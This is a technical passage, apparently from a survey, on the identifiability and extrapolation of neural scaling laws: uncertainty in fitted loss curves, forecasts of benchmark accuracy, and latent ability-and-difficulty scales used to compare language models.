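A second search looks for the highest forecast at a new scale. It ranks the boxes by the highest forecast each allows, discards those that contain no near-optimal fit, and stops when every curve in the top box fits within ε plus a small allowance η. The result is at least as high as every forecast from the near-optimal set and no higher than the highest forecast at tolerance ε + η. A mirror-image search finds the lowest forecast.

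In the worked example, the remaining half allows losses from 2.10 to 2.24 at 1,000,000×. Further splitting would lower the upper limit to about 2.17, the upper end of the prediction profile's interval for the same runs.

The computation required rises steeply with the number of parameters. In the worst case, halving the allowance multiplies the number of boxes by about 8 for a three-parameter law and 32 for a five-parameter law.

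### A small gap in loss, a large gap in compute

Mlodozeniec and Frei express disagreements between curves as a ratio of the compute needed to reach the same loss. Where a curve is flat, this ratio can be enormous even if the predicted losses are close. Along the law L = E + A x^(−α), a small change ΔL takes a compute factor of about

exp(ΔL/(α(L − E)))

and the denominator shrinks towards zero as the loss approaches its floor.

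The two curves used earlier to show the trade-off between irreducible loss and exponent predict losses of 2.016 and 1.936 at 1,000,000×, a gap of 4%. But the second curve reaches 2.016 at about 8,800×, so the compute needed to reach that loss differs 114-fold between the curves. The uncertainty is therefore about 4% for someone who only wants to predict a planned model's loss, but closer to 114-fold for someone choosing between two training methods by how much compute they would save.

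### What the search found

In the clearest result, Mlodozeniec and Frei generated ten synthetic losses between 10^17 and 10^21 FLOPs with 2% noise and fitted the three-parameter law to them. Two fits with fitting losses within 1% of the optimum differed 74.6-fold in the compute needed to reach a given loss at 300 times the compute of the largest run. That is the ratio between 3 × 10^23 FLOPs and 4 × 10^21, which is four times the largest run. Over all fits within 1% of the optimum, the certified range of losses at 3 × 10^23 FLOPs was 0.120 to 0.239. Finding each end of a range took at most 45 seconds.

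This example was designed to show the effect. The data come from a power law whose exponent switches from 0.47 to 0.33 partway through, a shape that the fitted law cannot reproduce. The generating formula gives a true loss of about 0.045 at 3 × 10^23 FLOPs, far below the whole certified range. The certificate covers only curves of the assumed form, and here all the near-optimal ones predict too high a loss.

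The minimum fitting loss was 5.92 × 10^−5 with a Huber threshold of 0.001, which means that the best curve missed the points by about 6% on average. Noise of 2% would account for an average miss of only 1.6%. The two curves fit equally poorly, and an analyst with even a rough idea of the noise would have rejected both based on this loss.

Mlodozeniec and Frei fitted the five-parameter law to four sets of real runs: 123 from Chinchilla, 133 from Llama 3, 149 from Apple and 81 from Delphi, an open family of models. They ran the standard fitting procedure from 3,125 starting points, then searched among curves that fitted at least as well as the result for those with the highest and lowest forecasts at 300 times the largest training compute and 20 tokens per parameter. The two curves' estimates of the compute needed to reach a target loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset.

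Neither 14 nor 146 measures the uncertainty of a forecast, because both figures mix ambiguity in the data with imperfect optimisation. The threshold was the fitting loss that the standard procedure reached, and the certified search showed that this loss was 2% to 180% above the minimum. With a perfect optimiser, the threshold would equal the minimum, and the range would normally shrink to a single curve however little the data constrained the curve at large scales.

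Part of the excess may be easy to avoid. Mlodozeniec and Frei averaged the Huber loss over the runs and kept the optimiser's default stopping rule, much the same combination that made the original Chinchilla fit stop too soon. Adding starting points does not reliably fix the problem. On the Llama 3 runs, 32 starting points gave a better fit than 3,125.

The ranges for the five-parameter law are also not certified, because certifying them at such small tolerances would have taken more compute than was available. The extreme curves come from a local search instead, so the true ranges at the same thresholds could be wider but not narrower.

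According to Marin Community's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the description page for one of the Delphi models, a forecast registered in advance predicted the loss of the largest Delphi run to within 0.2%, even though that run used about 300 times the compute of the runs behind the forecast. If the refitted Chinchilla law is roughly right about how flat the curve is at that scale, a 0.2% error in loss is equivalent to about an 11% error in compute, far less than a 14-fold range. This accuracy is compatible with the wide range because the search was designed to pick the most extreme curves, and nobody had to forecast with one of those. One success can't show how often such forecasts would come true, but it suggests that the middle of a wide range can be a good guess.

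### Bootstrap, posterior and near-optimal set

A Bayesian posterior weights each parameter value by its prior probability and by how well it fits the data. The table compares the posterior with the bootstrap and the near-optimal set.

| Method | What varies | What it captures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | The data | How far noise moves the best fit | Other good fits, if every refit starts from the same place |
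| Bayesian posterior | The parameters, weighted | The probability of each forecast, given the prior, noise model and formula | Curves that the prior excludes or the sampler never reaches |
| Near-optimal set | The parameters, unweighted | Every fit of the chosen form within the tolerance | How probable each fit is, and how new runs would change the set |

It is easy to produce narrow bootstrap intervals by accident. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) refits its law to 100 samples, each containing 90% of the runs drawn without replacement, and treats the narrow intervals as evidence that the estimates are stable. But samples that overlap this much understate the spread. If each sample contains a fraction f of the runs, the spread of the estimates is about √((1 − f)/f) times that of an ordinary bootstrap, or one third at f = 0.9. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026)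 uses a bootstrap that randomly perturbs the residuals, but it starts every refit from the original solution. If good fits lie in two separate regions, most refits will probably stay in the region where they started.

*M3* (2026) fits the loss law to 20 runs of a model of financial markets and explains more carefully what its bootstrap means. The 95% interval for the irreducible loss is 4.97 to 5.56, conditional on the chosen sizes and the formula. The paper adds that the interval leaves out variation between training runs, because each setting was run only once. This seems to slightly understate what the interval covers. The residuals do include that variation, but without repeated runs nobody can separate it from errors in the formula.

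A posterior can include several regions of good fits and gives each a probability, but when the data barely distinguish between these regions, the probabilities come mostly from the prior. In the three-run example with σ = 0.06, the best curve with no irreducible loss still has a likelihood about 40% of the maximum. Two analysts with different priors could therefore reach very different conclusions about irreducible loss, and so about distant forecasts. Sampling from the posterior can also fail. *Structured methods for parameter inference and uncertainty quantification for mechanistic models* cites a finding by Hines and colleagues (2014) that chains which fail to converge can reveal a non-identifiable parameter.

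*Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) shows that the prior and the curve family can matter more than the method of Bayesian inference. The paper tests several posteriors on 16 curves in which the error can fall, rise and then fall again. A power law with a floor, fitted by sampling, had an average log-likelihood of −10.8 on the points to be predicted, compared with 2.6 for the paper's own method, a neural network trained on 1.6 million synthetic curves. The power law's posterior therefore gave a typical point a probability density several hundred thousand times lower.

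A chain of power laws with breaks between them, fitted by the same sampling method, scored 1.25, so changing the formula alone closed most of that gap. The network's prior allows sudden changes of slope and upward stretches, and without those two features its score fell from 2.6 to 1.2. The prior also assumes that a curve that is falling when the data end will continue without another break. Lee and colleagues chose this assumption because such breaks are nearly impossible to predict and allowing them would make the intervals very wide. The choice is sensible for average accuracy, but the intervals then leave out later breaks, which a forecaster may worry about most.

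The near-optimal set needs no prior beyond the limits of the search region, but someone has to choose the tolerance, and Mlodozeniec and Frei leave open how to set it from the noise. Their real datasets contain one run per setting, so the noise level σ is uncertain. This matters because the tolerance for a given confidence level grows with the square of σ. In the three-run example, doubling σ from 0.02 to 0.04 lowers the bottom of the 95% interval for the irreducible loss from 1.64 to below 0.1.

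## Predicting benchmark scores from scale

Loss keeps falling as models grow, so every training run helps to fit its curve. Benchmark accuracy is harder to fit because it has a floor and a ceiling, and only runs that score between them show how fast it rises. Forecasters usually have results from small models that score near the floor and want to predict how large ones will score.

### What each stretch of an S-curve determines

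Let x be the base-10 logarithm of training compute. An S-curve with a floor and a ceiling is then

Acc(x) = b + a σ(k(x − x₀))

The floor is b, the height of the rise is a, the ceiling is a + b, the midpoint is x₀ and the steepness is k. Well below the midpoint, σ(z) is almost equal to e^z, which gives

Acc(x) ≈ b + a e^(−kx₀) e^(kx)

The height a and midpoint x₀ now appear only in the product a e^(−kx₀). Multiplying a by any factor r and moving the midpoint up by (log r)/k leaves the early part of the curve unchanged. Runs from this stretch can therefore show how fast accuracy is growing but not where it will level off.

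A four-parameter sigmoid is almost a straight line near its midpoint, so runs in that range determine only a slope and an intercept, and different combinations of the four parameters can fit them almost equally well. Estimating the parameters separately requires runs far enough from the midpoint on both sides to show the curve bending.

| Where the runs lie | What they determine | What stays open |
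|---|---|---|
| On the floor | b | a, k and x₀ |
| Rising, well below the midpoint | b, k and the product a e^(−kx₀) | a and x₀ separately |
| Close to the midpoint | The local accuracy and the slope, ak/4 | How ak divides into a and k, and where the curve flattens |
| On the ceiling | a + b | b, k and x₀ |

In principle, a curve's ceiling can be estimated early in its rise, because the curve falls slightly short of a pure exponential. With a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 100%, the shortfall at 5% accuracy is about 0.26 percentage points. Detecting that at two standard errors would take nearly 30,000 independent questions, even if the exponential were known exactly.

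Two example curves both have a floor of 0 and k = 2. The first has a ceiling of 100% and its midpoint at 10,000 times the compute of the smallest run. The second has a ceiling of 40% and its midpoint at about 3,500 times the smallest run's compute.

| Compute | Ceiling of 100% | Ceiling of 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| 10× | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 100× | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 1,000× | 11.9% | 10.1% |
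| 10,000× | 50.0% | 28.6% |
| 100,000× | 88.1% | 37.9% |

The gap is 1.8 points at 1,000×, which is less than two standard errors on a benchmark with 1,000 questions. At 100,000×, the gap is 50 points.

Forecasters often avoid the problem by fixing the floor and the ceiling in advance. The floor is easier to set, though it may differ from the score expected from guessing. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple, 2025) measured it by averaging the scores of ten tiny models. The averages were 29% on ARC-Easy and 21.5% on ARC-Challenge, two science tests where guessing would score about 25% because most questions have four options.

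Ceilings are harder to set in advance because benchmarks contain ambiguous and mislabelled questions, so even a perfect model may score below 100%. When Krajewski and colleagues estimated the ceilings from the data, they got 100% for seven of twelve benchmarks and plausible values between 90% and 95% for three. They got 78% for Winogrande and 51% for WebQS, which they consider unlikely to be correct. All the runs used in the fit scored far below 100% on those two benchmarks.

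Yet with the implausible ceiling, the forecast error for larger models on WebQS fell from 1.7 points to 0.3. Part of the improvement may come from a change in the fitting procedure, but a wrong ceiling can easily improve forecasts over a short extrapolation because it makes the curve bend more.

### Two models near zero

Fixing both ends of the curve leaves only k and x₀ to estimate, but the fit can still extrapolate poorly. Van Adrichem and colleagues fitted such a curve to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models on AIME, a set of 60 competition mathematics problems. The curve predicted a score of nearly 100% for the 32-billion-parameter model, which scored 12%.

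Their own data suggest how this can happen. With thousands of attempts per problem, the two small models score 0.175% and 0.665%. A logistic curve through those values predicts about 22% for the large model, which is too high but not absurd. The forecasting experiment used only ten attempts per problem, or 600 in all, so the smallest model should succeed about once on average and has roughly a one-in-three chance of never succeeding. If it never succeeds and the other small model succeeds at least once, the best-fitting curve becomes infinitely steep and jumps to 100% just above the second model's scale.

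### Going through the loss

Bhagia and colleagues predict loss from scale, then accuracy from loss. This avoids the problem of the accuracy floor, because the loss on a benchmark's correct answers keeps changing while accuracy doesn't. Krajewski and colleagues say the method fits multiple-choice results well, but note that it isn't obvious which loss to use for tasks such as writing code.

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues had an early success in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024). They trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters and related perplexity, the exponential of the loss, to the error rate on benchmarks. They report predicting the loss of two larger runs from experiments that used 300 times less compute, and each run's error rate, averaged over tasks, from experiments that used only 20 times less.

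An error in the predicted loss passes into the accuracy through the slope of the second curve. If that curve is g(L) = b + a σ(k(L − L₀)), an error of δL in the loss causes an error of about

δAcc ≈ a k σ(1 − σ) δL

The factor σ(1 − σ) is 1/4 at the midpoint and close to zero at either end. A forecast is therefore most sensitive to error where accuracy changes fastest, which is often the range forecasters care about.

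The two loss curves used earlier to show the trade-off between irreducible loss and exponent predict losses of 2.016 and 1.936 at a million times the smallest run's compute. Suppose the accuracy curve is known exactly, with k = −15 and a range from 25% to 100%.

| Midpoint L₀ | Accuracy at a loss of 2.016 | Accuracy at a loss of 1.936 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 58.0% | 79.2% | 21.2 points |
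| 1.7 | 25.6% | 27.1% | 1.5 points |

The same 4% disagreement about loss changes the forecast by 21 points on one benchmark and by almost nothing on the other. The second forecast looks robust only because the model still scores near the floor on that benchmark.

In practice, the accuracy curve also has to be estimated. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) points out that checkpoints make data for this easy to obtain. But if all the checkpoints score at the benchmark's minimum, the fit has the same problem as a direct fit to near-zero scores.

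Van Adrichem and colleagues showed this on GSM8K with ten models from the Delphi family. When they fitted both curves to the smaller models, the forecast was essentially a flat line at zero and missed the largest model's score by 16 to 24 points. They then added eleven outside models that scored higher than the target. This fixed the accuracy curve, but when they held out enough of the larger Delphi models, the loss forecast became slightly wrong. Because the target was near the steepest part of the curve, that small error made the accuracy forecast poor again. A laboratory training the largest model in the world could not use this remedy, because there would be no stronger models to include in the fit.

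The method can also work very well. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) fitted a separate loss law and accuracy curve for each of 17 tasks, then converted the average into a wider benchmark score called CORE. For a model left out of every fit, the forecast was 0.3837 and the observed score was 0.3865 ± 0.0015. The error was 0.3 points, though this was on an average over tasks that a filter had selected beforehand.

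### Fitting accuracy directly

Krajewski and colleagues argue that the detour through loss does more harm than good. For models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, they fit accuracy Q as a function of compute C:

−log Q = A/C^α

For multiple-choice tests, they first rescale Q so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1. The fitted curve of Q against log C is a lopsided S that rises fastest at Q = 1/e, or about 37%. It has only two parameters because both ends are fixed.

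They trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters, fitted the law to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOPs, and predicted runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The table shows average errors over the benchmarks.

| Method | Forecast error, points | Error on the fitted runs (root mean square), points |
|---|---|---|
| Direct power law | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Direct law with one break in the slope | 2.0 | 0.7 |
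| Two steps, linear link from loss to accuracy | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| Two steps, logistic link | 4.7 | 1.7 |

In a separate breakdown by benchmark, the direct power law has a slightly higher average error of 2.0 points, with errors ranging from 0.5 points on SciQ, a science test, to 5.6 on GSM8K.

The direct law with a break overfits mildly, matching the fitted runs best but predicting new ones less well than the simpler law. Krajewski and colleagues blame the two-step results on compounding errors and say that two-step fits often match the training data better. But in their own averages, the two-step fits match the training data worse than the direct power law does, so compounding can't be the whole explanation. The logistic link's four fitted parameters, which include a floor and a ceiling, may also matter.

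For the direct power law, they used only runs that scored at least 5 points above chance. This is sensible because lower scores are mostly noise, but the 1.5 points therefore apply only to benchmarks on which some model small enough to use for fitting already scores that far above chance. When they varied the compute available for fitting, each benchmark had a threshold below which forecasts were unreliable. The two-step methods needed much more compute than the direct laws before their forecasts became reliable.

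OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 is an earlier example of successful direct prediction, with a larger extrapolation in compute. According to Krajewski and colleagues, OpenAI fitted a power law to smaller runs and predicted the average logarithm of the pass rate on HumanEval from a thousand times less compute, although performance on individual problems sometimes got worse with scale.

### Jumps that come from the scoring rule

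In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues defined emergent abilities as those that larger models have and smaller models lack, and concluded that extrapolating from smaller models cannot predict them. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the apparent jump in ability can be an artefact of how the benchmark is scored.

Suppose an answer has ten tokens, the model gets each right with probability p, and the benchmark gives credit only if all ten are right. Accuracy is then p^10:

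| Probability per token | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 2.8% |
| 0.8 | 10.7% |
| 0.9 | 34.9% |
| 0.95 | 59.9% |

If a benchmark gives credit only when every token of an answer is correct, steady progress on each token appears as a long flat stretch in the score followed by a sudden rise. Scoring the probability of the right answer instead would show improvement throughout.

This toy model also leads to the direct law. The negative logarithm of accuracy, −log Q, is ten times the loss per token, −log p, so if that loss falls as a power of compute, −log Q does too. Lengthening the answer increases A and shifts the curve towards higher compute without changing α. If the loss per token can't fall below 0.05, accuracy on ten-token answers can't exceed e^(−0.5), or about 61%. Real benchmarks mix questions of different lengths and difficulties, so the law need not hold exactly for their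 averages. Krajewski and colleagues present it as an empirical finding and don't propose a mechanism.

Accuracy on multiple-choice tests depends on the probabilities a model gives the wrong answers as well as the right one. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.30 gets the question right if no wrong answer exceeds 0.28, but wrong if one of them has 0.35. The loss on the right answer is the same in both cases. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues discuss this problem in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) summarises their argument as follows: scoring only the model's top choice weakens the relation between loss and score. A forecast of accuracy therefore has to account for how the wrong answers' probabilities change with scale, which the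 loss on correct answers doesn't measure.

Smoother metrics remove only some of the jumps. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that others persist, for example where training runs with different seeds but otherwise identical setups fall into two groups, one with the ability and one without. The average over seeds may then rise gradually even though no single run does. Forecasters who predict the probability of the right answer also still have to convert it into accuracy if they need accuracy scores.

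### Making the benchmark easier

Another way to get small models off the floor is to help them. Van Adrichem and colleagues give each model a hint of adjustable strength H, such as the first part of a worked solution or a solution with some of its words masked. Above the floor, they assume that accuracy follows an S-curve in

β₁x + β₂H + β₃

where x is again the logarithm of compute. A stronger hint then has the same effect as a fixed amount of extra compute, so a small model with many hints supplies data from the bend and beyond. Setting H to 0 gives the forecast for the original benchmark.

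For the Delphi models, the best results came from a different kind of hint, which mixes each model's word choices with those of a stronger model that can see the solution. With this hint, a curve fitted to models trained with at most 10^20 FLOPs predicted the 10^23 FLOP model's GSM8K score of 25.9% to within 3 points, while a standard curve fitted to the same models was 13 points too low. Across all the families and benchmarks tested, the median error fell from 21 points to 4.3, but the standard curve was a weak baseline because it was a two-parameter logistic fitted to scores near zero.

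Some kinds of help are uninformative. If the evaluator gives the model the right answer with probability H, all models that score zero unaided get identical results at every H, so the evaluator can't tell from the hinted scores which model is closer to succeeding. The exchange rate between hints and compute is also only approximately constant. On the Delphi models, forecasts at long distances were well below the truth with masked solutions and well above it with truncated solutions. The average of the two forecasts did well partly because their errors had opposite signs.

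Noise between training runs also mattered. Across nine fits that used the stronger model, the mean error was 3.3 points when most compute budgets had three seeds, but 10.2 points when each had only one.

### How far the studies really disagree

The title of Lourie, Hu and Cho's 2025 paper, *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, seems to contradict the successes above. They re-examined the results that Gadre and colleagues had published for 46 tasks and found that a simple law related performance to loss on 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, larger models did worse, accuracy rose and fell, accuracy jumped, the results were too noisy, or there was no trend.

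| Study | Score predicted | Distance extrapolated | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gadre and colleagues | Error rate averaged over tasks | 20× | Forecast error on two larger models |
| Lourie, Hu and Cho | 46 tasks, one at a time | None | Whether a simple law fits closely |
| Krajewski and colleagues | 12 benchmarks, one at a time | Up to 6.7× | Forecast error, average of 1.5 points |
| Van Adrichem and colleagues, two-step test on small models | GSM8K | 10× or more | Forecast error, 16 to 24 points |

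The 39% figure and the successful predictions by Gadre and colleagues come from the same models, and both can be right because errors on individual tasks partly cancel in an average. If forecasts for 25 tasks each miss by 5 points in unrelated directions, the forecast of their average misses by only about 1 point. This doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a model will be able to do one particular dangerous thing.

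The conclusion also depends on how strict the criterion is. Lourie, Hu and Cho count sudden improvement as irregular because an S-curve is hard to extrapolate from its flat part, whereas Krajewski and colleagues fit the rise only after a benchmark's scores have left the floor. Some of the 28 irregular tasks may just lack data from the right range. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in a second collection of models because their losses were too similar, but did show one in the wider range of models from Gadre and colleagues. More data would not help with tasks on which larger models do worse, because a rising S-curve cannot describe them.

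A more serious objection to the two-step method is that the relation between loss and accuracy changes with the text used for training and for measuring loss. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, models trained on two web corpora followed the same curve when Lourie, Hu and Cho measured loss on one of those corpora. When they measured it on computer code, one corpus seemed much better than the other. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, the same change reversed which corpus looked better. In their later paper on small-scale experiments, Lourie and colleagues cite Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025), who found that loss corresponds to ability, even across architectures, as long as the training text stays the same. A ladder of small models is therefore useful for predicting a large model trained on the same mixture, but much less useful for predicting a competitor's model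 or next year's. For this kind of comparison, *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) replaces compute with abilities measured across model families.

GSM8K scores depend heavily on the training mixture. Krajewski and colleagues devoted a tenth of their training text to mathematics, and their held-out models, with at most 4 × 10^22 FLOPs, scored roughly 60%. The models they trained on general web text alone stayed at chance on mathematics. The Delphi models reached only 26% with 10^23 FLOPs. Scores were thus well past the start of their rise in the first family but had only begun to rise in Delphi, despite its greater compute. This difference largely explains why Krajewski and colleagues could forecast GSM8K from plain scores while the Delphi team needed hints.

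## Estimating ability and difficulty together

A ladder of small models describes one developer's recipe. To compare systems from different developers and years, researchers use one table of scores to estimate an ability for every system and a difficulty for every test. Nobody observes either quantity directly, so the same scores have to determine both.

### Shifts and stretches that change no prediction

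The two-parameter model predicts that system m scores σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)) on benchmark b. Take any constant δ and any k other than zero, and set

C′_m = kC_m + δ, D′_b = kD_b + δ, α′_b = α_b/k

The predicted score now depends on

α′_b(C′_m − D′_b) = (α_b/k)(kC_m − kD_b) = α_b(C_m − D_b)

Ability and difficulty scales are structurally non-identifiable because shifting both by δ, or multiplying both by k and dividing the slopes by k, leaves every prediction unchanged. The shift cancels when difficulty is subtracted from ability, and the stretch cancels against the slope. A negative k would give weaker systems higher ability values, so the analyst has to require positive slopes to rule it out.

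To see what the scores do determine, convert them to logits and compare three systems on one benchmark:

(logit p₁ − logit p₂)/(logit p₂ − logit p₃) = (C₁ − C₂)/(C₂ − C₃)

The slope and the difficulty cancel, so the data determine the ratio of one gap in ability to another. The zero point and the unit are set by convention, as they are in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

### Anchors, overlap and mixed results

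The scale has two free constants, so the fit needs two conventions to set them. Ho and colleagues use WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, as their anchor, fixing its slope at 1 and its difficulty at 0. They could equally have fixed the abilities of two systems. The choice of anchor can affect their estimates slightly because they penalise large parameter values, and the size of that penalty depends on the units. In a least-squares fit without the penalty, a different anchor would change only the scale's zero point and units. When they tried other anchors, their estimates changed very little.

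An anchor fixes the scale only for systems and tests that connect to it. If one group of systems took only old tests and another took only new ones, each group has its own zero and unit, so abilities can't be compared across the groups. One system that took both sets of tests links the zeros, but linking the units requires a second system of different ability. A single shared test can link both the zeros and the units, because it has a slope as well as a difficulty, provided that at least two systems of different ability in each group took it.

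Links can be too weak to estimate a new test's slope precisely. With two systems of known ability, the estimated slope is the difference between their logits on the test divided by the difference between their abilities. With 200 questions and scores near 70%, each logit has a standard error of about 0.15. The slope then has a standard error of 0.21 if the systems are one unit apart, but 1.06 if they are 0.2 units apart, which is too large to be useful when typical slopes are around 1. Ho and colleagues found that their ten best systems were all within about 0.2 units of each other. Ten systems spread evenly over that range would still give a standard error of about 0.74.

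Only the best systems score much above zero on the hardest new benchmarks. Ho and colleagues report much larger uncertainties for these benchmarks' difficulties and think the estimates are probably too high, because most of the scores come from the flat bottom of the curve. When they relaxed their requirement that each system have scores on at least four benchmarks, most ability estimates stayed about the same, but more systems got implausibly high or low values.

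Estimating a system's ability also requires that it pass some tasks and fail others. If a system fails every task, the likelihood keeps rising as its estimated ability falls, so no finite estimate is best. A system that passes every task has the same problem in the other direction. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reanalyzes METR's data using only the fully private tasks. GPT-2 and versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 had no successes on those tasks, so their time horizons were undefined and the reanalysis excluded them.

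A penalty on extreme values produces a finite estimate in such cases, but the penalty then largely determines the estimate. The penalty can also matter in milder cases. METR (2026) corrected a mistake in the penalty it used for its logistic curves, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20% and those of earlier systems by less. Recent systems pass most of the suite, so their results constrain the estimate less and a badly set penalty affects it more.

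### What the Epoch index can say

The Epoch Capabilities Index presents the same model on a different numerical scale. On the original scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60, o1-mini 2.16, o3 2.51 and GPT-5 2.65 (the last three at their high reasoning settings). Some natural readings of these numbers depend on the chosen scale:

| Statement | Does it survive a shift and a stretch? |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 is more able than o3 | Yes |
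| o1-mini is about half way from GPT-4 to GPT-5 | Yes |
| GPT-5 is 1.7 times as able as GPT-4 | No, because it depends on the zero |
| The best systems gain 0.55 units a year | Only if the unit is stated |
| The best systems gain about one GPT-4.5-to-GPT-5 gap a year | Yes |

Ho and colleagues also convert ability into METR's units, using systems that appear in both datasets:

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 C − 4.58)

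Rescaling the abilities would change both constants but not the predicted horizon. The fit has an R² of 0.85. By this formula, a gain of 0.55 units multiplies the horizon by 7.6, which corresponds to a doubling time of about four months.

The yearly gain doesn't depend much on which benchmarks are included. When Ho and colleagues dropped random subsets of benchmarks 100 times, the median gain was 0.54 units a year, with a 95% range of 0.43 to 0.64. The gain depends more subtly on the logistic curve, which defines what counts as an equal step in ability. A straight line cut off at 0 and 100% fitted about equally well, with an R² of 0.868 against 0.864 for the logistic curve. A different curve would mostly preserve the ranking but could space the systems differently. A trend that is straight on one scale may therefore bend on another, which matters for any claim that progress has sped up.

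Using whole-benchmark averages has another weakness. If someone split a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty, it would count twice in the fit, even though no system had answered any more questions. Analyzing individual questions would avoid this problem, but for many benchmarks only the averages are public.

Abilities from two separate fits can be compared only if the fits share an anchor. Ho and colleagues tested whether developers' systems look better on benchmarks that the developers report themselves. They fitted abilities separately to reported and unreported benchmarks, with one anchor benchmark in both sets, and repeated the analysis with about twenty different anchors. On average, abilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, which is two and a half months of progress at 0.55 units a year. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps as large.

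The remaining errors have a pattern that a single number per system can't describe, whatever its unit. Claude models do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, a test of identifying where a picture was taken. Gemini models tend to do the reverse.

### Several abilities can rotate

With several abilities, the logits of a system's scores become

η = Λθ + b

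Here θ contains the system's abilities, Λ gives how strongly each benchmark draws on each ability (its loadings), and b sets the level for each benchmark. For any invertible matrix M, replacing Λ with ΛM and θ with M⁻¹θ gives the same η. Requiring the abilities to be uncorrelated and have variance 1 rules out stretches but allows rotations and reflections.

For example, suppose a mathematics test depends only on a first ability and a reading test only on a second. After a rotation by 45 degrees, the first ability becomes "good at both" and the second becomes "better at mathematics than at reading". Both descriptions predict the same scores, so researchers can't use benchmark results to determine which is correct, and the names they give to abilities are partly a matter of convention.

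In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto choose the rotation with principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which scores vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. They applied it to 77 models from 21 families on eight benchmarks. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation and the first three for about 97%. Each ability is a weighted sum of observed scores, so no unobserved quantity has to be fitted. However, the benchmarks' ceilings also limit the abilities, which will stop separating systems once those benchmarks saturate.

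They then relate ability to training compute F within each model family f:

θ_m = u_f log F_m + v_f

Model families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into ability, which u_f and v_f describe, but they share the same relation between ability and performance on other tasks. Researchers can therefore fit that relation to dozens of models instead of the three to five in a single family. For plotting, Ruan and colleagues express each model's ability as the compute a Llama 2 model would need to match it.

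To test the method, they fitted the 47 models trained with at most 8.4 × 10^22 FLOPs and predicted the other 30. On four tasks that earlier work had called emergent, predictions from ability were much more accurate than predictions from compute alone. They also published their fitted curves in May 2024 and checked them four months later against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The forecasts held up well, which is good evidence because nobody could have tuned the curves to models that did not yet exist. Their prediction of GPT-4's performance as an agent was also accurate, but it is weaker evidence because GPT-4 was the only model held out on one of the two agent benchmarks.

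The main application uses a model's scores on simple benchmarks to predict its score on a harder one, so someone has to train the model first. Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, instead predict models that nobody has trained. For a model of family i with s parameters and t training tokens, their formula for skill k is

θ_ik = a_ik + β_k0 log s + β_k1 log t + β_k2 (log s)(log t)

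Only the starting level a_ik differs between families, so one small model from a family is enough to estimate it. With three skills, 12 benchmarks and 30 families, this law has 159 parameters, while a simpler law that gives every family its own level on every benchmark has 396.

Maia Polo and colleagues prove under what conditions the data determine these parameters. The accuracy floors and the S-shaped link from skill to score must be known, the skills must have a fixed mean and covariance, and no column of the loadings or of the model descriptions may be a linear combination of the others. Then b is unique, and the loadings and skills are unique up to a matrix M. If the skills are uncorrelated, M must be a rotation or reflection.

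The last condition can fail because developers often train all sizes in a family on the same amount of text. If every family did this, log t would be constant within each family, and no analysis could separate the effect of more text from the family's own level a_ik.

In the main test, Maia Polo and colleagues left out every model in a family except the smallest and predicted the missing models' scores on 12 benchmarks. Merging the benchmarks into a few shared skills gave errors similar to or lower than those of a version without shared skills. In most cases, the method still needs at least one model from the family. Its most flexible version learns the shape of the link with a neural network. That version is not guaranteed to extrapolate well, and the proof does not cover it.

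To interpret the skills, they chose a rotation that gives each benchmark few large loadings and named the results reasoning, knowledge and instruction following. The instruction-following interpretation did not hold when they used two or four skills instead of three. They also calculated how to divide compute between model size and training text to maximise each skill. At about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOPs, they recommended 72 billion parameters and 0.45 trillion tokens for reasoning, and 2.15 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens for knowledge. These recommendations deserve less trust than the score predictions, because a different rotation would define different skills with different best allocations. Also, 16 of the 18 recommended allocations lie at the edge of the range that the calculation allowed, so the limits influenced them more than any measured optimum did.

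### Time and compute rise together

Abilities on a common scale make it tempting to ask how much of AI progress comes from better algorithms and how much from more compute. A simple model is

C = k log F + g × (date) + constant

where k is the effect of compute, F is training compute and g is the yearly gain in ability at fixed compute. An analyst who wants to express algorithmic progress as a fall in the compute needed for a given ability calculates e^(g/k), the factor by which that compute shrinks each year.

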